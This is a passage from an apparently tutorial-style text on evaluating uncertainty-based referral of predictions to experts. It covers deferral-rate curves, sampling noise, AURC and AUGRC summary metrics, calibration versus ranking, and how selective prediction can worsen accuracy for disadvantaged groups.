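So far we have ranked the whole test set, which means a deferral rate of 30% sends 30% of the test patients to an expert. *To Predict or to Reject* also withholds fixed percentages of the test set. But a clinic sees patients one at a time and cannot wait to rank them all. It needs a threshold set in advance, such as an uncertainty score of 2.5, above which it refers the patient.

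Jesson and colleagues imitate this situation. For each deferral rate, they find the threshold that would withhold that share of the training data, then apply it to the test data. They use the training data because a clinic may not have a large enough test set. The horizontal axis therefore shows the share of training patients above the threshold, which can differ from the share of test patients above it.

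Suppose 10% of the clinic's training patients have scores above 2.5. The clinic then opens a branch where half the patients resemble the training group and the other half are over eighty. If 70% of the older patients score above 2.5, the branch will defer 40% of its patients (half of 10% plus half of 70%). The curve would still show the result at a 10% deferral rate.

This barely distorts a comparison with random deferral, because deferring patients at random leaves the expected error the same at every rate. But it can distort a comparison between two informative scores. If one defers 40% of the test patients and the other 15%, both at a nominal 10%, the first may have a lower error simply because it defers more patients. Plotting error against the share actually deferred would make the comparison fair.

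The two shares can differ even without a change in population. Models trained on a patient's record often agree more closely about that patient than about a new one. Uncertainty scores in the training data will then be too low, and a threshold based on them will defer more new patients than intended. Setting the threshold on held-out records from the same population avoids this problem but does not protect against a population shift. In an experiment in *A Call to Reflect*, thresholds chosen on held-out images to keep the error rate below 15% worked on new images of the same kind but began to fail when the images were corrupted.

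### Sampling noise

Error rates at the right-hand end of a curve are calculated from few people. One experiment by Jesson and colleagues uses test sets of 75 people. One wrong recommendation adds 1.3 percentage points to the error rate at a deferral rate of 0%, but 12.5 points at 90%, when about eight people remain.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a bound on this noise. If the threshold is fixed in advance and $n$ independently drawn cases remain, the probability that the observed error rate $\hat R$ differs from the true rate $R$ by more than $\epsilon$ is

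$$P\left(|\hat R - R| > \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 16 points with 75 people and 48 points with eight. A five-point margin would require 738 retained people, or 7,380 test cases at a deferral rate of 90%. The bound is cautious because it has to hold for any true error rate. An exact binomial interval, which Gogulapati uses in a one-sided form, is usually narrower. With one mistake among eight people, though, it still runs from 0.3% to 53%.

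Neighbouring points on the curve also share most of their cases. If the error rate stays low from 80% to 90% deferral, the second point is not independent confirmation of the first, because every case retained at 90% was also retained at 80%.

With simulated outcomes, the evaluator can reduce the noise by repeating the experiment. Jesson and colleagues run 1,000 repetitions on data from the Infant Health and Development Program, each with 75 of the 747 children as the test set, and report the mean and standard error across runs. If each of eight retained recommendations has a 12.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the error rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 11.7 percentage points. The standard error of the mean over 1,000 independent runs is 0.4 points.

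The small standard error describes the average curve. For a clinic with a single test set of 75, the relevant spread is still the standard deviation of 11.7 points. The runs also reuse the same 747 children, so even a very precise average is little evidence of how the score would do with children from elsewhere.

With several runs, drawing a curve for each and then averaging the curves is safer than pooling the predictions. Suppose one run's scores are all twice as large as another's. If we pooled the people from both runs and ranked them together, we would mostly withhold people from the first run, even if its predictions were no worse. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns of this problem in cross-validation, where each part of the data serves in turn as the test set for a separately trained model. Its pooled curve mixes confidence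 values that were rescaled differently for each model, so it can differ noticeably from the average of the separate curves.

If there is only one test set, the evaluator can estimate the noise with a bootstrap, which samples the test cases with replacement to make a new set of the same size and then recomputes the curve. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results at each deferral rate form a band. In the ten-patient example, 35% of the samples leave out the first patient, which removes the largest error from the curve. The band does not include variation from retraining the model. It also covers each deferral rate separately, so parts of the true curve may well fall outside it.

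A bootstrap can also give false certainty where few people remain. At a deferral rate of 90%, the example has one patient left, and the model's recommendation for him is correct. In over 99% of bootstrap draws, the last patient's recommendation is also correct, because the recommendations for the four least uncertain patients are all correct. Both ends of the 95% band for the recommendation error rate are therefore 0%. An exact binomial interval reflects the uncertainty better here. Even with no mistakes among eight people, its upper limit is 37%.

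Comparing two scores on the same cases removes much of the noise, because a test set with unusually hard cases raises both curves. Suppose that in three runs, the first score gives errors of 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, and the second gives 0.6, 1.3 and 2.2. The two ranges overlap widely, but the second score is better by 0.2 or 0.3 every time. The evaluator should therefore calculate the difference within each run or bootstrap draw, and put the interval around that difference. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) does this for several uncertainty measures, resampling within each part of its cross-validation.

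Pairing cannot make up for too few informative cases. Suppose a second score ranks our ten patients in the same order as the first, except that it withholds the fourth before the third. The curves differ only at a deferral rate of 30%, where the second score's mean squared error is 0.43 instead of 1.00, so its apparent advantage depends on the order of those two patients. The second score never does worse in a bootstrap draw, but the two scores tie at 30% in about three quarters of the draws.

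## Reference curves and summary numbers

A mean squared error of 0.50 at a deferral rate of 40% is hard to judge on its own because it also depends on how large the errors were before any deferral and how unevenly they are spread across patients. If all ten patients in the example had the same squared error, no ranking could change the average. Evaluators therefore compare a deferral-rate curve with two others, one for a useless ranking and one for a perfect ranking, and often summarize the gaps between the curves in a single number.

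### Random deferral

Random deferral leaves the expected mean error unchanged at every deferral rate, because every patient is equally likely to remain. For the ten patients, the expected curve is a horizontal line at 2.00.

The curve from a single random order will stray from this line, and more so as fewer patients remain. Across random orders, the standard deviation of the mean squared error is 0.92 with five of the ten patients left and 2.76 with one left.

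The random-deferral line is flat only if the error is an average over people, and root PEHE is the square root of an average. It is 1.41 days with all ten patients. With one patient left, it is that patient's absolute error, which averages 1.00 days across the ten. Expected root PEHE therefore falls under random deferral, even though the ranking contains no information. An evaluator who averages root PEHE over many runs should average the random baseline in the same way instead of drawing a horizontal line.

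### Oracle deferral

Oracle deferral withholds people in order of their true error, largest first. Ilg and colleagues draw the resulting curve on their sparsification plots as a lower bound. The ten patients' squared errors, from largest to smallest, are 9, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 and four zeros. As each patient is withheld, the mean squared error falls from 2.00 to 1.22, 0.88, 0.43, 0.33, 0.20 and then zero. The curve for the uncertainty score matches the oracle curve up to a deferral rate of 20%, then rises above it because the third most uncertain patient has no error.

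The oracle order depends on the measure of error. For the recommendation error rate, it starts with the two patients who got the wrong recommendation, so the curve reaches zero at a deferral rate of 20%.

Real scores usually cannot reach the oracle curve, because they can only predict the typical size of an error. If every patient's estimated effect had a normally distributed error with the same variance, no score could do better than random deferral, but the average height of the oracle curve would be about 23% of the overall mean squared error. Part of the gap between a score's curve and the oracle curve therefore comes from random variation in the errors that no score could predict.

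### The areas between the curves

The usual summary number is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Franc and colleagues calculate it as the average of the curve's $N$ points. If $\ell_1$ is the error for the most certain person and $\ell_N$ the error for the least certain,

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell_j$$

The inner sum divided by $k$ is the selective risk when $k$ people remain. For the ten patients, the AURC is 0.658, against 0.506 for the oracle and an expected 2.00 for random deferral. These three numbers give the other common summaries:

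| Quantity | Calculation | Ten patients | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | Average of the ten points | 0.658 | AURC |
| Excess over the oracle | 0.658 − 0.506 | 0.152 | e-AURC, AUSE |
| Gain over random deferral | 2.00 − 0.658 | 1.342 | AURG |
| Normalised gain | 1.342 / (2.00 − 0.506) | 0.90 | One minus the relative AURC |

The excess AURC (e-AURC) comes from work on classification, and the area under the sparsification error (AUSE) comes from computer vision. They are the same quantity if they use the same errors and averaging method. The horizontal axes of their curves run in opposite directions, but this doesn't change the area. The area under an accuracy-rejection curve is one minus the AURC.

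Ilg and colleagues introduced the AUSE because each method they compared had different errors and therefore a different oracle curve. On a dataset of animated film scenes, an older method called ProbFlow had almost the same oracle curve as one of their networks. Its AUSE was higher, at 0.173 against the network's 0.128, because its uncertainty estimates ranked its errors less well.

The area under the random gain, or AURG, measures the distance from the random-deferral curve. *Adaptive confidence thresholding for monocular depth estimation* (2020) and *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) report it alongside the AUSE for models that estimate depth from a single image. The AUSE and AURG always add up to the gap between random and oracle deferral, which is 1.494 for the ten patients. So when two scores rank the same predictions, the one with the lower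 AUSE also has the higher AURG.

Both areas depend on the scale of the errors. Suppose a second model's estimates are off by twice as many days for every patient, and its score ranks the patients in the same order. Each squared error is then four times as large, so the AUSE rises from 0.152 to 0.609 and the AURG from 1.342 to 5.368. The normalised gain is still 0.90, because the factor of four cancels.

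*Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) removes the scale differently, by dividing the AUSE by the overall mean error. This gives 0.076 for the ten patients. But the AUSE has no clear upper bound, as that paper notes. If a model's only mistake in ten cases is on the least uncertain one, the divided AUSE is 2.83. With one such mistake in 10,000 cases, it is 9.79.

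Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, use the relative AURC, which is 0 for the oracle and 1 for random deferral. They test models that identify molecules from mass spectra, and their main model ranked the right molecule first only 13% of the time. For yes-or-no mistakes with an overall error rate of $\varepsilon$, the area under the oracle curve is approximately

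$$\mathrm{AURC}_{\text{oracle}} = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

With an error rate of 87%, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.60. The best score in the comparison achieved 65% of the possible gain over random deferral (a relative AURC of 0.347), although its AURC of about 0.69 looks poor. Scores based on the model's uncertainty about parts of the molecule achieved only 6% to 8% of the possible gain.

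Even after subtracting the oracle, the score depends on the model's error rate as well as the quality of the ranking. By the same formula, a useless ranking has an e-AURC of 0.18 if the model is wrong 20% of the time, but only 0.05 if it is wrong 5% of the time.

The normalised gain also depends on what counts as an error. The ranking of the ten patients has a normalised gain of 0.90 for squared error but only 0.56 for wrong recommendations, because one of the two wrong recommendations is sixth in the order. Ten patients are too few for a firm conclusion. Under random deferral, the area for squared error has a mean of 2.00 and a standard deviation of 0.77, so the ranking's area of 0.658 is less than two standard deviations below the mean.

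Different papers may also calculate the area differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* joins the points with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the range they cover, from $1/n$ to 1. For the ten patients, this would give 0.620 instead of 0.658. The choice matters little with thousands of cases, or when a paper uses the same rule for every method it compares.

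### How much one error weighs

The AURC gives some errors far more weight than others. The most certain person belongs to the retained set at every point on the curve, and accounts for a larger share of the average each time someone else leaves. The least certain person counts only at the first point. In general, the $j$-th most certain person contributes $\ell_j/k$ to the selective risk whenever $k \ge j$ people remain, so the weight of that person's error in the AURC is

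$$w_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=j}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

With ten patients, the AURC weights the squared error of the most certain prediction by 0.293 and that of the least certain by 0.010, a ratio of 29. In the example, the least certain prediction has a squared error of 9 and contributes 0.09 to the AURC. The third most certain prediction has a squared error of only 1 but contributes 0.143.

Zhou and colleagues derive the weights for a large population. A case that is more certain than a share $q$ of the others has $-\ln(1-q)$ times the average weight. This factor is 0.69 for a case in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one that is more certain than 99% of the others. Only the most certain 37% of cases have more than the average weight. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) compares these weights to those of the inverse focal loss, a training objective that emphasises confident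 predictions.

### Generalised risk

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that the AURC gives too much weight to confident mistakes. They propose replacing selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the total error on the retained set $S_d$ by the number of all predictions:

$$R_{\text{gen}}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S_d}\ell_i$$

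For the ten patients, the generalised risk is 2.00, 1.10, 0.70, 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0 and 0. The curve cannot rise, because withholding a patient never adds to the total error and the denominator stays the same. At 30% and 70%, where the selective risk increases, the generalised risk does not change.

A falling curve is not evidence of a good score here, because random deferral gives a straight line down to zero and even a misleading score gives a curve that ends at zero.

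Each error now counts for $1/N$ at every point where the person remains, so its weight in the average is

$$v_j = \frac{N-j+1}{N^2}$$

With ten people, the weight is 0.10 for the most certain prediction and 0.01 for the least certain, so the ratio between them falls from 29 to 10. The average of the ten points is 0.52. Traub and colleagues call this average the area under the generalised risk coverage curve, or AUGRC.

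Traub and colleagues point out that Malinin and colleagues had already plotted this quantity as an "error-retention curve". Franc and colleagues use the same average, under the name SELE loss, to train uncertainty scores. They chose it because it approximates the AURC and is easier to minimise.

### The case for the AUGRC

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a summary number. It should depend on both the model's accuracy and how well the uncertainty score ranks its mistakes, and it should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same. It should reflect how many swaps would correct the ranking. It should also work with any uncertainty score and any measure of error. In their assessment, only the AUGRC meets all five, while the AURC fails the requirements about improvement and swaps.

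To measure the ranking, they use the failure AUROC, written $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For yes-or-no mistakes, the AUGRC depends only on this number and the accuracy:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC}_f)\cdot \mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{acc})^2$$

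In the ten-patient example, the recommendations have an accuracy of 0.8. The wrong recommendation is more uncertain than the right one in 11 of the 16 possible wrong-right pairs, so the failure AUROC is 0.69. The formula gives an AUGRC of 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. Averaging the ten points gives 0.08, but the difference disappears in large samples.

In a large sample, the AUGRC is the probability that a randomly drawn person is retained with a wrong recommendation when the threshold is the uncertainty score of a second randomly drawn person. Normalising it in the same way as the AURC gives $2\,\mathrm{AUROC}_f - 1$, which has no accuracy term.

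Three hypothetical models show how the two areas can disagree. Each makes ten yes-or-no predictions, and rank 1 is the most certain.

| Ranks of the mistakes | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | Average generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The model with mistakes at ranks 4, 5 and 6 has a better AURC than the one with mistakes at ranks 1 and 10, even though it is less accurate and has a lower failure AUROC. Traub and colleagues construct a similar case with 20 predictions and regard it as proof that the AURC can improve when a model gets worse.

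This argument assumes that the failure AUROC is the right measure of ranking quality. The AURC never gets worse when a mistake becomes a correct prediction, or when a mistake swaps places with a less certain correct prediction, but it gives some swaps more weight than others. A clinic that retained only three of its ten patients would have no mistakes with the less accurate model and one with the more accurate model. If it retained five or more, the more accurate model would be better.

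Traub and colleagues also found a reversal in real data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one method was more accurate than another and ranked its mistakes better, but had a worse AURC. The more accurate method made 446 mistakes, and four very confident ones caused the first four peaks in its selective risk. The images behind both methods' most confident mistakes were highly ambiguous or had the wrong label, so the AURC may amplify label errors. Tests with simulated treatment effects have no wrong labels, but a single confident mistake can still dominate the area.

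They then ranked 13 uncertainty scores on six image datasets, using 500 bootstrap samples of each test set. Replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. The rankings were stable under each measure, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the changes. But some of the underlying differences were small. On the original BREEDS test set, for example, one score moved from seventh to second place, but the AUGRCs of the best nine scores lay between 0.0063 and 0.0070.

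A summary number can also be better for a less accurate model. Malinin and colleagues proposed an area based on the F1 score, where higher is better. Traub and colleagues show that, with a perfect ranking, this area is highest at an accuracy of about 56%. By their formula, such a model has an area of 0.71, while a model that is always right has 0.61.

### The case for selective risk

Selective risk is the error rate among the retained predictions. Suppose a clinic defers 90 of its 100 patients, and five of the other ten get the wrong recommendation. The generalised risk is 5%, but the selective risk is 50%, which is the chance that a patient who gets a recommendation gets a wrong one. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for describing a system with a fixed threshold and object only to averaging it over thresholds.

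Franc and colleagues interpret the AURC as the expected selective risk when the retained share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For example, suppose ten clinics use the same model on the same ten patients. The first clinic keeps the model's recommendation for one patient, the second for two, and so on up to ten. The AURC is the average of the clinics' mean errors, so the clinic that keeps one recommendation counts as much as the clinic that keeps all ten.

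The average generalised risk (AUGRC) instead gives each recommendation equal weight. Together, the ten clinics issue 55 recommendations with a total squared error of 52, or 0.95 per recommendation. In large samples, this pooled error is twice the AUGRC. The dispute is therefore partly about whether to average over deferral rates or over recommendations. Averaging over deferral rates suits evaluators who want every rate to count equally, including those at which few people remain. Pooling makes the result depend mostly on low deferral rates.

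The AURC has remained in use since Traub and colleagues criticised it. In 2026, Jürgens and colleagues normalised it to separate the quality of the uncertainty score from the model's error rate.

*UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that when only right and wrong answers are counted, two systems can have identical selective risk at every deferral rate even though their mistakes differ in harm. Suppose two models each give two wrong recommendations, at the same places in the ranking. For each model, one mistake loses a patient half a good day a month and the other loses ten. The model that is more certain about the ten-day mistake is worse, but both models have the same AURC and AUGRC. *UtilityBench* also constructs cases where the system with the better AURC has the worse result once harm is counted. A clinic can avoid this problem by plotting good days lost instead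 of wrong recommendations, since both areas can use any measure of error.

### Estimating the area from a sample

The area under a curve computed from a small test set is a biased estimate of the area for the whole population. Zhou and colleagues show that the sample version of the AURC tends to give too much weight to uncertain cases and too little to the most certain ones. If the uncertainty score is informative, most errors are among the uncertain cases, so the AURC tends to be too high. With only one person in the test set, there is nothing to rank, and the expected AURC is the overall error. Comparing an AURC from 75 people with one from 10,000 can therefore be misleading.

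The bias disappears as the sample grows. Zhou and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate shrinks at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$, slightly slower than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 cases reduces the error bound by a factor of seven, instead of ten.

They also tested the SELE loss as an estimate of the AURC, on images and product reviews. It was too low, and doubling it usually made it too high. More data didn't help, as we would expect if the SELE loss is the average generalised risk, because it would then converge to something other than the AURC. It was still useful for training. Fine-tuning a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 with the SELE loss gave an AURC of 0.0447, the same as fine-tuning with the AURC itself and better than the 0.0497 from a standard loss.

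### Stopping the curve early

The full area includes deferral rates such as 95%, which few clinics would accept. Khalin and colleagues stop at 80%, reasoning that beyond that point single errors matter too much and the model would be of little use. Their "area above the curve" is the gap between the oracle's accuracy and the score's accuracy up to this limit, so it is a truncated AUSE.

The cut also removes much of the objection to the AURC's weights. With 10,000 cases, the most certain one has 9.8 times the average weight in the full AURC, but no case has more than about 2.0 times the average weight if the average covers only deferral rates up to 80%. That is almost the same maximum as in the AUGRC, and the curve still shows the error rate among retained cases. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some deferral rates are irrelevant.

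The choice of limit can change which model has the better AURC. Over the full curve, the hypothetical model with mistakes at ranks 4, 5 and 6 scores 0.26, which is better than the 0.30 of the more accurate model, with mistakes at ranks 1 and 10. Stopping at 80% deferral removes only the last of the ten points, but it reverses the order, as the first model now scores 0.29 and the second 0.23. The evaluator should therefore set the limit before seeing the curves, based on how many cases the experts can take.

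## What a falling curve does not show

### Ranking and calibration

Multiplying every patient's variance by 1,000 makes the uncertainty intervals about 32 times as wide but leaves the deferral-rate curve unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order. Any other change that preserves the order, such as taking the logarithm of every variance, has no effect on the curve either. The curve therefore cannot show whether a model is overconfident. Detecting overconfidence requires a test of calibration, the match between the stated uncertainty and the actual errors.

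A model can have the right interval coverage but a useless uncertainty ranking. Suppose the errors in the migraine clinic's estimates are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one day for half of the patients and three days for the other half. The model gives everyone an interval of 4.93 days on either side of the estimate. These intervals contain the true effect for nearly everyone in the first half and 90% of the second half, so the overall coverage is the intended 95%. But everyone has the same uncertainty score, so we can only withhold estimates at random, and the expected mean squared error stays at 5. A score that was higher for the second half would have reduced it to 1 at a deferral rate of 50%.

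A model can also rank its errors perfectly and still give intervals that are far too narrow. Suppose the estimates for five patients are off by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 days, and the model gives them standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The ranking is perfect, so the curve matches the oracle curve. But a 95% interval extends only 1.96 standard deviations either way, about a fifth of each patient's actual error, so none of the five intervals contains the true effect. This is easier to fix than a poor ranking, which no multiplier can improve, because multiplying the standard deviations by ten would make all five intervals contain the true effect.

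To check calibration, an evaluator counts how many intervals contain the true value. The evaluator should also report the intervals' width, since an interval of a thousand days either way always contains the effect. The count must also cover enough cases. Van Amersfoort and colleagues plot 95% intervals from one run on the infant-health data and point out that two of a dropout network's intervals miss the true effect. If the plot covers a full test set of 75 children, even perfectly calibrated 95% intervals would miss nearly four times on average, so two misses are not a sign of overconfidence.

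Ranking and calibration also diverge in trained networks. In *Hinge-Wasserstein*, Xiong, Jonnarth and colleagues (2023) trained networks to locate a line in a noisy image. Half the training images had two lines, but the label gave only one, picked at random. The right prediction for such an image is a probability distribution with two peaks. The AUSE does not test whether a prediction has both peaks, because it only measures how well the uncertainty orders the errors. Xiong and colleagues therefore added the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between the predicted distribution and the true one.

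Lower is better for both AUSE and the probability score. Among the four versions trained on single labels, the one with the best AUSE for the line's slope (22.0, against 63.5 to 90.5 for the others) had the worst probability score (9.5, against 6.8 to 8.7) and was the least accurate at locating the lines.

Recalibrating a classifier can change how it ranks cases by confidence. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two classes this preserves the order of the cases, but with three or more it may not. Suppose a network has three classes. For one image, its highest raw output is 2 points above each of the other two. For another, it is 1 point above the second-highest and far above the third. At a temperature of 1, the network's confidence is 79% for the first image and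 73% for the second. At a temperature of 2, it is 58% for the first and 62% for the second, so the order reverses.

Wolf, Balaji and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures*, tested temperature scaling on a network that labels every pixel of a driving scene. They found no temperature that was best by all the measures they compared, including the AUSE. An evaluator who recalibrates a classifier should therefore redraw its curve.

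### An example with treatments over time

Hess, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) tested both interval coverage and ranking in *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation*. They studied patients who receive a series of treatments and are measured at irregular times. Their model, the BNCDE, uses a neural network to update a summary of each patient's history as measurements and treatments come in. The network's weights are random and drift over time. Each draw of the weights gives a different prediction, and the spread of these predictions is the epistemic uncertainty. The model also estimates the noise in the outcome.

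"Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation" compares the BNCDE with TE-CDE, an earlier model by Seedat and colleagues. Both models keep a running summary of the patient's history, but TE-CDE computes it with fixed weights. TE-CDE's uncertainty estimate comes from dropout in the last step, which turns the summary into a prediction, so the estimate leaves out any uncertainty about the summary itself.

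Hess and colleagues simulated the patients with an established model of lung tumours. Each tumour grows towards a maximum size, and chemotherapy and radiotherapy shrink it at rates that vary between patients. The simulation assigns each patient at random to one of two schedules: weekly chemotherapy for five weeks and then radiotherapy for another five, or both treatments every two weeks for ten weeks. Random assignment rules out confounding. Hess and colleagues trained the models on 10,000 patients with 55 days of history each. They simulated another 10,000 under both schedules, so they knew the effect of choosing one over the other.

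The first test measured the coverage of intervals with stated levels from 95% to 99%, for predictions one to three days ahead. The BNCDE's coverage almost always met or exceeded the stated level. TE-CDE's often fell short, even though its intervals were typically wider, which is possible because its predictions were less accurate. Its intervals also leave out the noise in the outcome, so they would be somewhat too narrow for observed tumour sizes even if its epistemic uncertainty were right.

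Hess and colleagues then wanted to compare the epistemic uncertainty of TE-CDE and the BNCDE on its own. They did not consider the variances directly comparable, because TE-CDE's comes from switching off units in the last step and the BNCDE's comes from random weights throughout the network. A deferral-rate curve avoids this problem because it only requires each model to rank patients by variance. They therefore borrowed the test from studies of treatments given at a single point in time, including the one by Jesson and colleagues. They withheld the patients with the highest variance and plotted the mean squared error of the estimated effects, normalising each curve. TE-CDE did little better than random deferral, while the BNCDE's error fell as the most uncertain patients were withheld.

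Interval coverage could not have shown whether either model's uncertainty estimates identify the patients to refer. The BNCDE's intervals combine epistemic uncertainty with outcome noise, and the noise alone might have made them wide enough to reach the target coverage. Multiplying the width of TE-CDE's intervals by a constant might have corrected their coverage, but the model's nearly flat deferral-rate curve means that wider intervals would still not have shown which patients to refer.

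The BNCDE's intervals were too wide on semi-synthetic data from intensive care, which a deferral-rate curve could not have shown. Every interval contained the outcome, even those with a stated level of 95%. Hess and colleagues regard this caution as desirable. They also found that increasing the random drift in the weights made the intervals more cautious, so coverage depends partly on a setting that the researcher chooses. They drew no deferral-rate curve for the intensive-care data, so the tumour simulation is the only evidence for the ranking.

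### Better predictions or a better ranking

A model can have a lower curve because its predictions are better. We need to compare each model with its own result under random deferral to see what the uncertainty score contributes.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues report both results for six models on the infant-health data. They deferred 10% of the children in the standard version and 50% in a harder version, where the test population differs from the training population. The table gives root PEHE and the percentage by which deferring on the model's own score lowers it compared with deferring at random.

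| Model | Shifted population, 50% deferred: random | By uncertainty | Fall | Standard population, 10% deferred: random | By uncertainty | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (a sum of many small decision trees) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 31% | 1.90 | 1.60 | 16% |
| BTARNet (a TARNet with dropout) | 2.2 | 1.2 | 45% | 1.10 | 0.76 | 31% |
| BCEVAE (a network that infers hidden factors) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 32% | 1.80 | 1.47 | 18% |
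| DKLITE (a neural network with a Gaussian process) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 31% | 1.74 | 1.34 | 23% |
| Ensemble of five TARNets | 1.74 | 1.19 | 32% | 1.14 | 0.76 | 33% |
| DUE | 1.63 | 1.05 | 36% | 0.91 | 0.48 | 47% |

DUE has the lowest error after deferral in both versions. In the shifted population, it also has the lowest error under random deferral, and deferring by its uncertainty score reduces that error by 36%, compared with 45% for BTARNet. Much of DUE's advantage there comes from better predictions. BTARNet's figures have wide margins (2.2 ± 0.3 and 1.2 ± 0.1), so its score may not be better than DUE's. In the standard population, DUE has both the best predictions and the largest reduction.

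In the shifted population, the ensemble and BTARNet have almost the same error once the most uncertain predictions are withheld, at 1.19 and 1.2. The ensemble would probably be the better choice for a clinic that deferred nobody or could not use the uncertainty scores, because its error under random deferral is 1.74, against 2.2 for BTARNet. A clinic that compared only the first two errors would miss this difference.

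The percentage fall in error, too, depends on both how well the uncertainty estimates rank the predictions and how unevenly the errors are spread. The normalised gain corrects for the spread.

Swapping the scores is a more direct check. The evaluator ranks DUE's predictions by DUE's variance and then by BTARNet's, and does the same with BTARNet's predictions. If one score works better on both sets, it is the better ranking. If each score works better on its own model's predictions, both contain information about their own model's mistakes, and the clinic should use each score only with its own model.

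### Who is left after deferral

Deferral can lower the error by removing the patients for whom treatment matters most. Suppose half of the clinic's patients would gain eight good days from the drug and the other half would gain one, and the model always estimates half of the true effect. Its estimates are off by four days for the first group and by half a day for the second, so root PEHE is 2.85 days. If the first group has the higher uncertainty scores, deferring it reduces root PEHE to 0.50 days. But the remaining patients would all gain one day, so the clinic would not need a model to predict their benefit.

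The evaluator can detect this by comparing the model at each deferral rate with a constant guess equal to the average true effect among the remaining patients. With everyone included, the constant guess is 4.5 days and its root PEHE is 3.5, so the model's 2.85 is better. At a deferral rate of 50%, the constant guess has no error and the model is worse.

Noisy outcomes can also make the curve fall if the evaluator measures error against individual outcomes. Withholding the patients with the noisiest outcomes then lowers the error, even if the model estimates average outcomes no more accurately for the remaining patients. In a simulation, the evaluator knows the noise variance and can subtract it.

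A curve can also fall while the error in every group stays the same. Suppose the mean squared error is 1 for patients under sixty and 4 for an equal number of older patients. The uncertainty score is higher for every older patient than for any younger one, but random within each age group. At a deferral rate of 25%, half of the older patients have been deferred, and the overall error has dropped from 2.5 to 2.0. The error is still 1 among younger patients and 4 among the remaining older ones. The clinic could have drawn the same curve by deferring older patients first, in random order, so it should compare the score with simple rules like this one.

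One group's results can even get worse while the average improves. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets in which a misleading clue often accompanies the right answer. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung from a chest X-ray. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients who have no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

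Jones and colleagues deferred the cases each network was least confident about. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On the dataset where the task was to recognise celebrities' hair colour in photographs, accuracy fell in the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy before deferral. On three datasets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose at some deferral rates and fell at others. On the fifth, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. Ranking cases by dropout gave similar results.

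They explain this with the margin, which is the network's confidence in a prediction, with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A confidence threshold of $\tau$ withholds every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the margins in a group, the accuracy among its retained cases is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

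Accuracy at a given threshold is the share of confident right answers divided by the share of all confident answers, right or wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that if the distribution is symmetric and meets a mild condition on its shape, as normal distributions do, raising the threshold increases accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in a group that starts below 50%.

Suppose one group makes up 10% of the cases and its margins are normally distributed with a mean of −0.5, while everyone else's have a mean of 1.5. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1, the results are as follows:

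| | Accuracy before deferral | Accuracy after deferral | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 31% | 18% | 62% |
| Everyone else | 93% | 99% | 30% |
| All cases | 87% | 95% | 33% |

The worst group has more of its predictions withheld than the other groups do, and its remaining predictions are less accurate than before. An evaluator who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and approve the system.

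Some groups are harder to classify, so we should not expect equal accuracy after deferral. Jones and colleagues therefore compare each group with a "group-agnostic reference". At each threshold, the reference keeps as many right answers and as many wrong answers as the real system, but selects each set at random, regardless of group. In our example, the system keeps 72% of the right answers and 28% of the wrong ones. Keeping those shares of the worst group's answers would raise its accuracy from 31% to 53%, but the real system lowers it to 18%.

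The networks in the experiments also did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. Jones and colleagues prove that this group cannot do better than the reference at any threshold if its margins are distributed like everyone else's but shifted downwards, and the distribution has a single smooth peak like that of a normal distribution. Our example meets these conditions.

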